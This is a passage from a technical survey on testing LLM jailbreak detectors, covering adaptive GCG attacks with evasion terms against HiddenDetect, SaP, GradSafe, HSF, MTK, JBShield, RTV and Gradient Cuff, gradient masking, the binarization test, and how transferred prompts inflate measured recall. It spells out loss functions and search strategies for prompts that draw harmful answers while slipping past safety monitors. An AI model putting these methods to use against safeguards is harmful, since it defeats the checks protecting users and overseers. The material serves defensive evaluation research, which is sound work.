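where τ is the detector's threshold. This is zero whenever the detector would let the prompt through, so the search can then concentrate on the target model. If the next swap pushes the score back above τ, the penalty returns.

### Tests on four detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, used a joint objective to attack four published detectors. All four read the internal workings of the target model, so one program could compute the gradients of both terms. The evasion term in each case was the detector's own score or a simple function of it:

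- HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. The evasion term adds up the cosine similarities over the layers that the detector monitors.
- SaP learns a region of "safe" activations with flat sides, and flags prompts that fall outside it. The evasion term measures how far outside the prompt lies, and is zero inside.
- HSF feeds activations from the last layer into a small neural network, which estimates the probability α that the prompt is a jailbreak. The evasion term is −log(1 − α).
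- For GradSafe, which compares weight gradients, the evasion term is the detector's usual score.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detector on 500 new harmless prompts and 500 attacks. The table shows the true positive rate for ordinary GCG and for the version aimed at each detector. The last column gives the share of the aimed attacks that drew a harmful answer from Llama 2, whether or not the detector flagged them.

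| Detector | Ordinary GCG, Llama 2 | Aimed at detector, Llama 2 | Aimed at detector, Vicuna | Harmful answers, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 81% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 57% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 67% |

HiddenDetect, SaP and GradSafe caught most ordinary GCG attacks on Llama 2 but almost none of those aimed at the detectors. HiddenDetect flagged these aimed attacks less often (4%) than harmless prompts (9%). HSF's detection rate on Llama 2 fell much less, but HSF already missed most of the ordinary attacks.

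To succeed, an attack must both draw a harmful answer and escape detection. Zhang and colleagues estimate the share that did both by multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch attacks that draw a harmful answer and attacks that don't. The assumption hardly matters for HiddenDetect on Llama 2, where 81% of attacks drew a harmful answer and 96% escaped, so between 77% and 81% must have done both. It matters more for HSF, where 67% drew a harmful answer and 72% escaped. The reported estimate is 48%, but the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 67%.

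These results fit with other work on detectors that read activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that probes with high recall on ordinary jailbreaks often lost most of that recall under direct attack.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their loss as (1 − λ)*L*_adv + λ*L*_evasion, which expresses the same trade-off on a different scale. They used λ = 0.1 for three of the detectors, giving the evasion term one ninth the weight of *L*_adv. The pressure to evade still differed between detectors, because HiddenDetect's term is a sum over 14 layers and can range from −14 to 14, while SaP's falls to zero as soon as the prompt enters the safe region. Zhang and colleagues chose the λ that produced the most harmful answers, whether or not the detector caught them. Another λ might have produced more attacks that both drew a harmful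 answer and evaded the detector, so the tests may understate how weak the detectors are.

Their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), did far better in similar tests. On Llama 2, it flagged 95% of ordinary GCG attacks and 76% of attacks designed to evade MTK. On Vicuna, it flagged 85% of the attacks designed to evade it. MTK keeps a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer of the target model, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. It then flags prompts whose ranks follow an unusual pattern from layer to layer.

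A rank stays the same under most small changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked MTK with three substitutes based on distances, which do change smoothly. They tried nine weights for each on Llama 2. One substitute pulled the prompt's activations towards the nearest harmless example at every layer:

| λ | Drew a harmful answer | Flagged by MTK |
|---|---|---|
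| 0.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% |

The left half of this table shows that, as expected, fewer attacks worked as the weight on evasion increased. But MTK also flagged more of the attacks, when the heavier weight should have helped them escape, so lowering this substitute evidently did not lower MTK's real score. The substitute that Zhang and colleagues considered strongest pulled activations towards the harmless examples and away from the harmful ones. Attacks using it still drew harmful answers at every weight, but MTK's detection rate varied between 71% and 95% with no clear trend.

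The comparison between MTK and the other four detectors is therefore uneven. Attacks on the other four could use gradient descent on the detector's own score, while attacks on MTK used it on a quantity only loosely related to MTK's score. These tests can't show whether MTK is harder to fool or only harder to attack with gradients.

### When the detector has a different tokeniser

Guard models are often separate from the target model and may split text into tokens differently. GCG builds its shortlist from a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues note that a tester can add up the lists from several models that share a tokeniser. If the vocabularies differ, the entries no longer correspond. A word may also be one token in one model and three in another, so the positions in the suffix do not line up either.

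Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, argue that this protects their system. The system passes each prompt to a very small language model, which writes 20 draft replies. Llama Guard 2 checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of them are unsafe. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large target model. Against the published attack methods GCG and AutoDAN, the system reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with using Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone.

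An attack on this system needs a prompt that makes the target model comply but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues write the joint loss as

*L* = −log *p*_target(*y*\* | *x*) + λ log *p*_draft(*y*\* | *x*),

so that the second term penalises prompts that are likely to get the harmful opening from the draft model. They point out that a gradient search on this loss would need the same vocabulary in both models, or would have to use only the tokens that the models share. Their draft models do have different vocabularies from their target models.

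The restriction weakens the attack, though how much is unclear. If two models share 10,000 tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible 20-token suffixes falls from about 10⁹⁰ to 10⁸⁰, which is still enormous. The bigger problem for the attacker is that many of the best swaps at each step may use tokens that are no longer allowed.

The mismatch also affects only the shortlist. To compute a candidate's actual loss, the tester can convert it back to text and split that text with each model's own tokenizer. A search that draws its shortlist from the target model alone can therefore still choose among the candidates by their joint loss, but it would probably need more steps because the shortlist doesn't take the detector into account.

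Cai and colleagues did not run the attack, so their argument about vocabularies remains untested. The loss they propose might also have given a misleadingly good result. A prompt that makes the draft model refuse would score very well on the second term, which is meant to reward evasion, but their system treats such a refusal as a sign of a harmful prompt. The search could therefore lower its loss by producing prompts that the system blocks. A better evasion term would reward harmless drafts that aren't refusals.

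### When the detector reads the reply

When a detector reads only the prompt or the activations it causes, the tester can compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the suffix directly. When a detector reads the reply, the target model has to write that reply first, which interrupts the gradient calculation.

At each point in its reply, the model computes a probability for every token and then picks one. Suppose it always picks the most likely one, and "a" has a probability of 51% and "the" 49%. A small change to the prompt that moves these to 50.5% and 49.5% changes neither the reply nor the detector's score. A slightly larger change switches the word, and the score jumps. The gradient of the score with respect to the prompt is therefore zero almost everywhere, even if the detector is easy to fool.

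Testers have several ways round this, each with its own weakness.

The tester can write a fixed harmful reply in advance and compute the detector's score as if the target model had produced it. This works for a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. It also works for a probe on the target model, because the activations at each word of the reply depend on the prompt. It fails for a classifier that reads only the reply, because changing the suffix in the prompt doesn't change the score. With any of these detectors, the model may write something different when it generates its own reply.

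The program can give the detector a blended reply, using an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, in place of a single token at each position. Gradients pass through the average, but the blend doesn't match any text that could be written, so the detector may score the real reply differently. This method also needs a detector with the same vocabulary as the model that writes the reply.

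**Sampled replies.** The choice of a token is abrupt, but the probability of a whole reply changes smoothly with the prompt. If *R*(*y*) is 1 when a reply *y* is harmful and escapes the detector, and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected success rate is

∇E[*R*(*y*)] = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)].

The tester can estimate the right-hand side by sampling replies and scoring them. *AdversariaLLM* includes REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that uses feedback from a judge in this way. The method takes a lot of compute and needs some of the sampled replies to succeed. If one reply in a thousand succeeds, a batch of 100 samples contains no success about 90% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

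A tester can attack the detector in two stages. The tester first searches for a form of harmful reply that the detector lets through, then for a prompt that makes the target model write in that form. Each search has its own loss that the tester can optimize. But the attack fails if either stage fails, and the target model may be unable to produce the reply found in the first stage.

Ordinary GCG is particularly badly suited to this type of detector because its loss covers only the opening of the reply, which is usually innocuous, and doesn't shape the harmful text that follows. An attack on the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* has to keep the score below the threshold at every token, so a single revealing phrase several hundred words into the reply makes the attack fail.

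## When an attack fails for its own reasons

If ordinary GCG fails against a detector that checks replies, the cause may be GCG's loss function, regardless of how good the detector is. A simple calculation shows how much evidence an attack's failure provides for the detector.

Suppose a tester thinks a new detector is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that the attack always fails against strong detectors. If the attack also fails against 80% of weak detectors, a failure raises the probability that the new detector is strong from 50% to only 56% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4)). If the attack fails against just 10% of weak detectors, a failure raises that probability to 91%.

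An attack can fail against a weak detector because the gradients carry no useful information, the loss is badly chosen, the attack uses too few steps or restarts, parts of the system have no derivative, or the code contains mistakes. It can also fail because the tester optimised it on another model, or because a term that penalises disagreement between two detectors stalls the search.

### Gradient masking

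Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of gradient masking that follow from a defence's design and hide its weakness without removing it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the system has no usable derivative or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness, so a gradient from a single run may point the wrong way.
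- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing, or grow enormously, as they pass through a very long computation.

A detector can mask its gradients by being very confident. Many detectors turn a raw score *z* into a probability *s* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose derivative is *s*(1 − *s*). At *z* = 20 this is about 0.000000002, and a program that uses 16-bit numbers will round it to zero. The search then has no gradient to follow, although the detector may be easy to fool. Testers can fix this by using *z* in the loss instead of *s*.

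Athalye and colleagues give a remedy for each form. For a part with no derivative, the program runs the real system forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation only when it computes the gradient. For a random defence, it averages the gradient over many random draws. For a very long computation, it searches over a different set of variables whose gradients behave better. The researchers examined nine image defences from a 2018 conference that their designers had presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly.

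Gradient masking weakens GCG less than it weakens attacks on images, because GCG measures the real loss of each candidate before choosing one. If the gradient is useless, its shortlist of candidates is no better than a random selection, and GCG becomes a slow random search.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

1. An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small ones.
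2. An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.
3. The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input.
4. Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails.
5. Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Most of these have a counterpart for text. For the third, the tester can let the search rewrite the whole prompt and optimize only the evasion term. Any usable detector passes many harmless prompts, so a search that can't find one isn't working. For the fourth, the tester can replace GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token swaps. If the success rate stays the same, the gradient wasn't helping.

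Gradients can be unsound even when none of these signs appear. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking.

### JBShield

The JBShield detector reads the target model's activations at the last token of a prompt and computes two scores. The toxic score measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests rather than harmless ones. The jailbreak score measures how much it resembles known jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, so an attacker needs to push only one below its threshold.

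*JBShield* (2025) tested its detector against three adaptive attacks, one of them based on GCG, with 50 prompts for each target model. The paper says the attack objective included weakening the toxic concept and enhancing the jailbreak concept, and it reports "exceptional robustness". The GCG-based attack had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar re-examined the detector in *Revisiting JBShield* and could find neither a detailed description of the loss nor any public code.

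The researchers wrote their own loss functions and revised them after each failure. The first targeted only the model's tendency to refuse, using the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Others targeted JBShield's two scores, and the final one targeted both refusal and the toxic score. The table shows results for 100 harmful requests, using the best layer setting for the losses that include refusal. The last column counts the requests for which the suffix both evaded JBShield and got the model to give a harmful answer.

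| What the loss targeted | Suffixes produced | Over toxic threshold | Over jailbreak threshold | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 98 | 93% | 100% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score only | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Both scores equally | 98 | 72% | 28% | 14 |
| Toxic score only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 47 |

The final loss succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. Derya and Sunar publish this as 53.4% because they divide by the 88 suffixes that the search produced. Across five settings of that loss, the rate averages 46.2% by their measure, or about 43% of all requests. Targeting the toxic score alone also succeeded on 47 of 100, although they conclude that an attack on JBShield needs to address both refusal and the detector. The choice of which of the detector's two scores to target mattered most.

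The row for both scores shows how a reasonable-looking loss can fail. Changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. The jailbreak score was much easier to lower, and the search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt. The search therefore usually evaded detection by lowering the jailbreak score, and suffixes that did so drew no harmful answers when the loss targeted that score alone. A tester who had tried only the loss for both scores would have reported a success rate of 14%.

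The original 0% can't be bad luck, because an attack that succeeds on 47% of requests has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing 50 times in a row. A small budget alone is also unlikely to explain it, since the final attack needed only 40 steps on average. The loss could have been wrong, but it was described in words as weakening the toxic concept and enhancing the jailbreak concept, which matches the prompts that later beat the detector. The cause could be the weights, the stopping rule or a bug, and nobody can tell which without the formula or the code.

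When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the new attack still succeeded between 44% and 64% of the time. They tested only Llama-3-8B, so the results don't show how JBShield would do on the other models its designers used.

### RTV and the defender's own attack

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It computes 15 numbers for each prompt, which are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. It then measures how far these numbers lie from those of a group of known prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

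*d* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)),

where *f* is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers usually vary together. RTV measures the distance to a harmless group and to a harmful group, and flags prompts that are far from both. It lets ordinary harmful requests through and leaves the target model to refuse them.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It caught all of them at a false positive rate of 5% and 81% of them at 1%. But this is a static test, because the prompts were made to beat a different detector. Their activations had also given Derya and Sunar the idea for RTV.

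They also attacked RTV with two new losses and full knowledge of the detector. The better attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. They report this as a 13-fold increase. But they stopped every search at 600 steps, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 15, no matter how strong RTV was. The ratio mainly shows that most searches ran for nearly all 600 steps without succeeding.

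There are also problems with the loss. In both attacks the printed evasion term is

λ/(*d*² + ε),

where *d* is the distance from the harmless group and ε is a tiny constant. The search tries to lower its loss, and this term falls as *d* grows. The formula therefore rewards prompts for moving away from the harmless group, although Derya and Sunar say it was meant to pull them closer. The code may be right where the formula is wrong. The printed loss for JBShield's two scores has a similar sign error, and that attack did lower the toxic score. But they chose λ by trying five values from 0.1 to 5 on 20 prompts, and the smallest worked best. That is what one would expect if the term were getting in the way, and it also suggests that they should have tried smaller values. They say they will release the code after peer review.

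Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. They argue that a prompt must align with the refusal direction at layer 18 to look harmless, but move away from that direction to avoid a refusal. Their measurements seem to contradict this. At that layer, harmless prompts had positive values, harmful ones had strongly negative values, and successful attacks on JBShield had values near zero. The attacks had therefore moved harmful prompts towards the harmless range, and moving them further in the same direction would have served both aims. The aims could still conflict at deeper layers, which a suffix seems to control less well.

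RTV also shows the second of the five warning signs. PAIR, which uses no gradients and was run without any knowledge of RTV, evaded it on 42% of prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 7%, because it doesn't require a harmful answer from the target model. But it shows that many jailbreak prompts lie inside the region that RTV classifies as normal, and the gradient attack may have failed to reach them.

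A defender's own failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one budget, found little. The 7% is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Defenders also have a reason to stop early. Derya and Sunar kept revising their loss against JBShield until it worked, but a defender whose attack fails already has the result they need for their paper. Derya and Sunar's test of RTV is still more useful than the original test of JBShield, because they published the loss, the weights and the budget, so other people can find its faults.

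### Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff (2024) includes an older example of an adaptive attack that did not reach its target. The paper's detector flags a prompt if the norm, or size, of its refusal-loss gradient exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues revised GCG to lower this norm, then measured how far the norm fell.

| Target model | Threshold | Median norm, ordinary GCG | Median norm, revised GCG | 25th percentile, revised GCG |
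|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 429 | 1,013 | 930 | 693 |
| Vicuna | 131 | 876 | 636 | 375 |

The revised attack lowered the norm, but not nearly enough. On Vicuna, at least three quarters of the attack's prompts still had norms more than 2.8 times the threshold.

The attack optimised a substitute for the norm. Its loss rewarded replies that opened compliantly, both for the original prompt and for copies with random noise added to their embeddings. This is a sensible substitute because if the model complies with every copy, its refusal rate hardly changes and the norm is small. One difference from the norm is that the loss covers only the opening words of a reply, while the detector looks for stock refusal phrases anywhere in it.

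Hu and colleagues had good reason to use a substitute, because the norm depends on counts of refusals among sampled replies and so has no usable derivative. GCG could skip the derivative and compute the real norm for each candidate, but with 512 candidates and up to 110 replies for each, one step could take 56,320 replies. Ranking candidates with the substitute and computing the real norm for only the best few would need fewer replies.

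They conclude that the attack failed because it couldn't get the norm below the threshold. This is accurate, but it doesn't show that no suffix could do so. They also say that a suffix that must work on all the noisy copies is much harder to find, but this is a difficulty for the search and may have little to do with the detector's strength.

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as stopped if either Gradient Cuff flagged it or the target model refused it. The 88.0% of revised GCG prompts stopped on Vicuna may therefore include some that would have failed without a detector.

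### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Testers can check an attack by running it on a system that they know is vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed such a check for image classifiers and called it the binarization test. It keeps most of the defended classifier but replaces the last layer, so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each image, the tester does the following:

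1. Take random altered copies of the image. Most lie well within the limit on how much an attacker may change it, and at least one lies exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies through the original classifier up to its last layer, and record the results.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the copies inside the limit from those at the limit. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new classifier. The copies at the limit count as successful attacks, so the attack has at least one solution to find.
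5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to see how easy the test is.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds a solution. Zimmermann and colleagues require this score to be at least 0.95 and well above the score of the random changes.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the tester redraws the planted copies until the detector accepts them, so the attack has to fool the classifier without being flagged. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the tester plants copies that the detector flags and reverses its verdict, so the attack has to find an input that the detector would normally reject. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

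Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Earlier work had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the test results led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two. For the first, the original attack scored 0.04 because the defence's designers had left part of the network updating itself while the attack ran. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%. The second defence was a detector, and its designers had used an attack that didn't take the detector into account. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99, and accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

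Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had given it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was so easy that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing the test also doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks failed it but still broke their defences.

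The test would need changes to work on text. An activation probe is the easiest case, because it is a small classifier on top of fixed features. A tester could choose some suffixes that draw harmful answers, retrain the probe to accept them, and see whether the attack succeeds. A single planted suffix might be impossible to find among about 10⁹⁰ possible ones, so the tester would need to plant many.

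A simpler test of an attack would be to run it on a deliberately weakened detector. Derya and Sunar found that a version of RTV that reads only layer 25 missed 31% of the prompts from the JBShield attack, which wasn't designed to evade RTV. An attack that was designed for RTV should beat this version much more often. If it didn't, its 7% success rate against the full detector would be very weak evidence that the detector is robust.

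### Loss curves, budgets and undefended models

A record of the search can often show why it failed. The tester should plot each term of the loss and the detector's real score at every step:

- If the loss is still falling when the search ends, the budget was too small.
- If the evasion term falls but the detector's score doesn't, the term is a poor substitute for the score, as in the tests of MTK.
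- If neither moves, the gradient may be useless, the weight λ too low, or the code wrong.

The tester should also report how the success rate changes with the number of attack steps. If the rate is 10% after 250 steps, 20% after 500 and 35% after 1,000, then 35% is clearly not the limit, and the tester should continue until the rate levels off.

Restarting a search from a new suffix sometimes helps more than running it for more steps. For the better attack on RTV, Derya and Sunar report that successful prompts took 181 steps on average, and they take this as a sign that the remaining prompts were inherently harder. Some of those searches may instead have got stuck. Three searches of 200 steps from different starting suffixes would have used as much compute as one of 600, and might have shown which explanation is right.

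Testers should also run the attack on the target model with no detector, to check that it can draw harmful answers, but success there doesn't show that the attack is strong enough to test a defended model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports running GCG on 60 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 53% with Llama-3-8B, and on none when the same model had Circuit Breakers, a training-based defence. The paper's own attack succeeded on 62% with Circuit Breakers, so GCG's result made the defended model look much safer than it was.

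### The worst case for each request

Any one attack can fail for its own reasons, so testers should run several different kinds and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) applies the same idea to different settings of one attack. It defines union coverage as the share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeds.

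On Mistral 7B without a detector, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with the best of nine settings, which combined three prompt templates with three limits on the number of rounds. At least one of the nine settings succeeded on 88% of requests. An attack that teaches the model a cipher was tested with 36 settings on Llama-3.1-8B, also without a detector. The best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 43%.

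Part of the increase comes from having more tries. With the highest limit on rounds, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. At least one of them succeeded on 88%, compared with the 93% expected if their successes had been independent. Each template may succeed on some requests where the others fail, but running the best one three times might have raised its success rate by a similar amount. A fair comparison between one attack and a union of several needs the same total budget for both.

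Two kinds of attack are less likely to share a weakness than two settings of the same attack. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that the best single search beat a specially trained guard model on 47 of 50 items. Adding GCG raised the worst case to 49, even though it was run on only 20 of the 50.

### Whether a standard attack exists

Researchers on image classifiers can use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that needs little tuning and gives different defences a common test. Limbach and colleagues say that jailbreak research has no equivalent, and they offer their own attack as a step towards one. It trains a language model to write prompts, using a judge's scores for the target's replies, and needs no access to any model's weights. They call it "adapting" rather than "adaptive" because it learns from the responses of whatever system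 it attacks, including any detector, without anyone having to rewrite it for each defence.

It did well on systems with detectors. On Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 87% of the 60 requests without a detector and 55% with a guard model that checked both prompts and replies. The best other attack succeeded on 38% with the guard model. Limbach and colleagues treated GCG as inapplicable to such combined systems. A tester with the weights of both models could still try a joint loss, although a detector that reads replies makes this difficult.

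The attack isn't yet a standard test. It can do poorly when the training target and the real target differ a lot in robustness, and then needs retraining on the real one. It also depends on the judge that scores the replies during training. Even a widely accepted standard attack could still fail for its own reasons. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the binarization test to two image defences that attacks from AutoAttack's collection had badly weakened. Those attacks failed the test, so even stronger ones probably existed. A standard attack is most useful as a first test, because it can expose a weak detector with little effort. If the detector passes, the tester still has to design an attack for it.

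## How transfer between models flatters a detector

Designing an attack for each detector takes a lot of work, so testers often borrow prompts that somebody optimised on another model, called the source. Using such prompts against a new model is a transfer attack. Borrowed prompts can enter a test in three ways, and each can raise the measured detection rate:

- In target-to-target transfer, the tester takes jailbreaks made on one target model and replays them on another that has the detector in front of it. Many no longer draw a harmful answer, but the tester still counts them as attacks that the detector caught.
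- In detector-to-detector transfer, the tester takes prompts that fooled one detector and tries them on another. The new detector may catch them only because the search never looked for its weaknesses.
- In target-to-detector transfer, the tester takes jailbreaks made on the target model alone and shows them to a detector. They may all work on the target model, but nothing in the search pushed them to look harmless.

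One test can involve more than one kind of transfer. If a tester optimises suffixes on Vicuna, replays them on Llama 2 and tests a new detector on them, the result depends on both target-to-target and target-to-detector transfer.

### Jailbreaks that stop working

Suppose a tester replays 100 jailbreaks on a new target model, and only 30 still draw a harmful answer. The model refuses the other 70 or answers them with nonsense. The detector flags all 70 failed attacks and 10 of the 30 that work. The tester reports a recall of 80%, but the detector caught only 33% of the working attacks.

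In general, write *w* for the share of prompts that still work, *r*_work for the detector's recall on those, and *r*_dud for the share of duds it flags. The apparent recall is

*R* = *w* · *r*_work + (1 − *w*) · *r*_dud.

The table keeps the invented detector the same and changes only how well the attacks transfer.

| Prompts that still work | Recall on working attacks | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
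| 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 33% | 80% |
| 5% | 33% | 97% |

The detector seems to improve as the target model gets harder to jailbreak, because it gets credit for blocking prompts the model would have refused anyway.

A reader who knows the apparent recall *R* and the share *w* of prompts that work can calculate limits on the detector's recall on working attacks. It is at least (*R* − (1 − *w*))/*w* and at most *R*/*w*, with both limits capped to the range from 0 to 100%. If apparent recall is 80% and 30% of the prompts work, recall on working attacks could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If 20% of the prompts work, the lower limit is zero. If the tester doesn't report how many prompts work, the reader can't set a useful lower limit.

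The apparent recall is too high only if the detector flags duds more often than working attacks. A detector that reacts to strings of gibberish may flag both equally often, in which case the duds don't bias the estimate. For a detector that reads replies, the apparent recall is usually too low, because a dud typically produces a harmless refusal, which the detector should let through. If such a detector flags 27 of the 30 harmful replies and none of the refusals, its apparent recall is 27%, although it caught 90% of the working attacks.

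To correct for this, the tester should run every prompt on the new target model with the detector off and compute recall only on the prompts that work. This leaves a smaller sample. Catching 10 of 30 attacks gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 19% to 51%, so a tester who expects 30% of prompts to transfer should start with several hundred. The tester should also run each request without its suffix. If the target model answers the plain request, the suffix wasn't needed, and the prompt is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

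### Why some suffixes carry over

How often a transferred suffix fails depends on the suffix, the request and the two models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for properties that predict success. For each of four target models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

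The best predictor overall was how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. If *v* is that direction, *a* the activations for the plain request and *a*′ the activations once the suffix is added, then

push = ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ − ⟨*a*′, *v*⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2, with the other measured properties held at their averages. On three of the four models, requests that were more strongly aligned with the refusal direction to begin with were harder to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one mattered much less, and explained under 5% of the variation on every model.

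These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also ran an experiment on Llama 3.2 in which they added a reward for push to GCG's loss. With the best of six reward weights, the share of request and suffix combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The low starting figure matters more for testing detectors, because it means that more than 98% of combinations failed even on the model for which GCG had optimised the suffixes.

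The transfer comparison covered only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Push again predicted which of the Llama suffixes would work on Qwen. Successes in the other direction were so rare that no property was a statistically significant predictor. If this pattern holds for other pairs, a tester who makes attacks on the model that is easiest to break will find them sooner, but more of them will fail on other models.

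Suffixes from the same procedure vary a lot in strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes on the small model Gemma 2, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The stronger suffixes had more influence over the last few tokens the model processes before replying, and the request itself had less. These figures measure transfer to new requests on the same model, so they don't show how well the suffixes transfer to other models.

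A detector's measured recall can depend heavily on which suffix the tester picks. If a suffix works on 2% of requests, attaching it to 100 new requests will produce about 98 failed attacks and two successful ones. A detector that flags every failed attack would have an apparent recall of about 98%, even if it missed both successful ones.

There is good reason to expect this pattern in some detectors. Ball and colleagues found that the least successful suffixes barely changed how closely a harmful prompt aligned with the refusal direction, while the most successful ones sharply reduced the alignment. HiddenDetect, which Zhang and colleagues attacked, flags prompts whose activations align with a direction associated with refusals. A detector of this type should therefore catch failed attacks easily but have difficulty with working ones. This is an inference, since Ball and colleagues didn't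 test any detectors.

### Prompts that fooled another detector

A prompt transferred from one target model to another can fail to jailbreak the new model, and a prompt transferred from one detector to another can fail to evade the new detector. In the second case, the tester may mistake the prompt's failure for the detector's robustness.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) attacked a small detector based on the language model DeBERTa. The detector scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and flags scores of 0.5 or above. Leong used GCG to find 20-token suffixes that brought the scores of harmful prompts below 0.5. The search did not optimize for getting a harmful answer from a target model, so the attack tested only evasion, and the prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

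Leong then tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model roughly a hundred times larger than the DeBERTa detector, on 50 suffixes that had fooled the smaller model. Some lowered Llama Guard 3's score, for instance from about 0.99 to 0.81, but none brought it below 0.5. The 95% upper bound on the transfer rate is 7.1%, because at that rate all 50 suffixes would fail only 2.5% of the time.

The bound applies to suffixes that GCG optimised on one small classifier for 250 steps. It doesn't limit how often a search using Llama Guard 3's own gradients would succeed. Reporting that Llama Guard 3 caught all 50 successful gradient attacks would describe the same result, but would make the guard model sound much stronger than the evidence warrants.

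#### Scores before the attack

A transfer rate should count only prompts that the new detector flags without the suffix:

transfer rate = (prompts flagged without the suffix but not with it) / (prompts flagged without the suffix).

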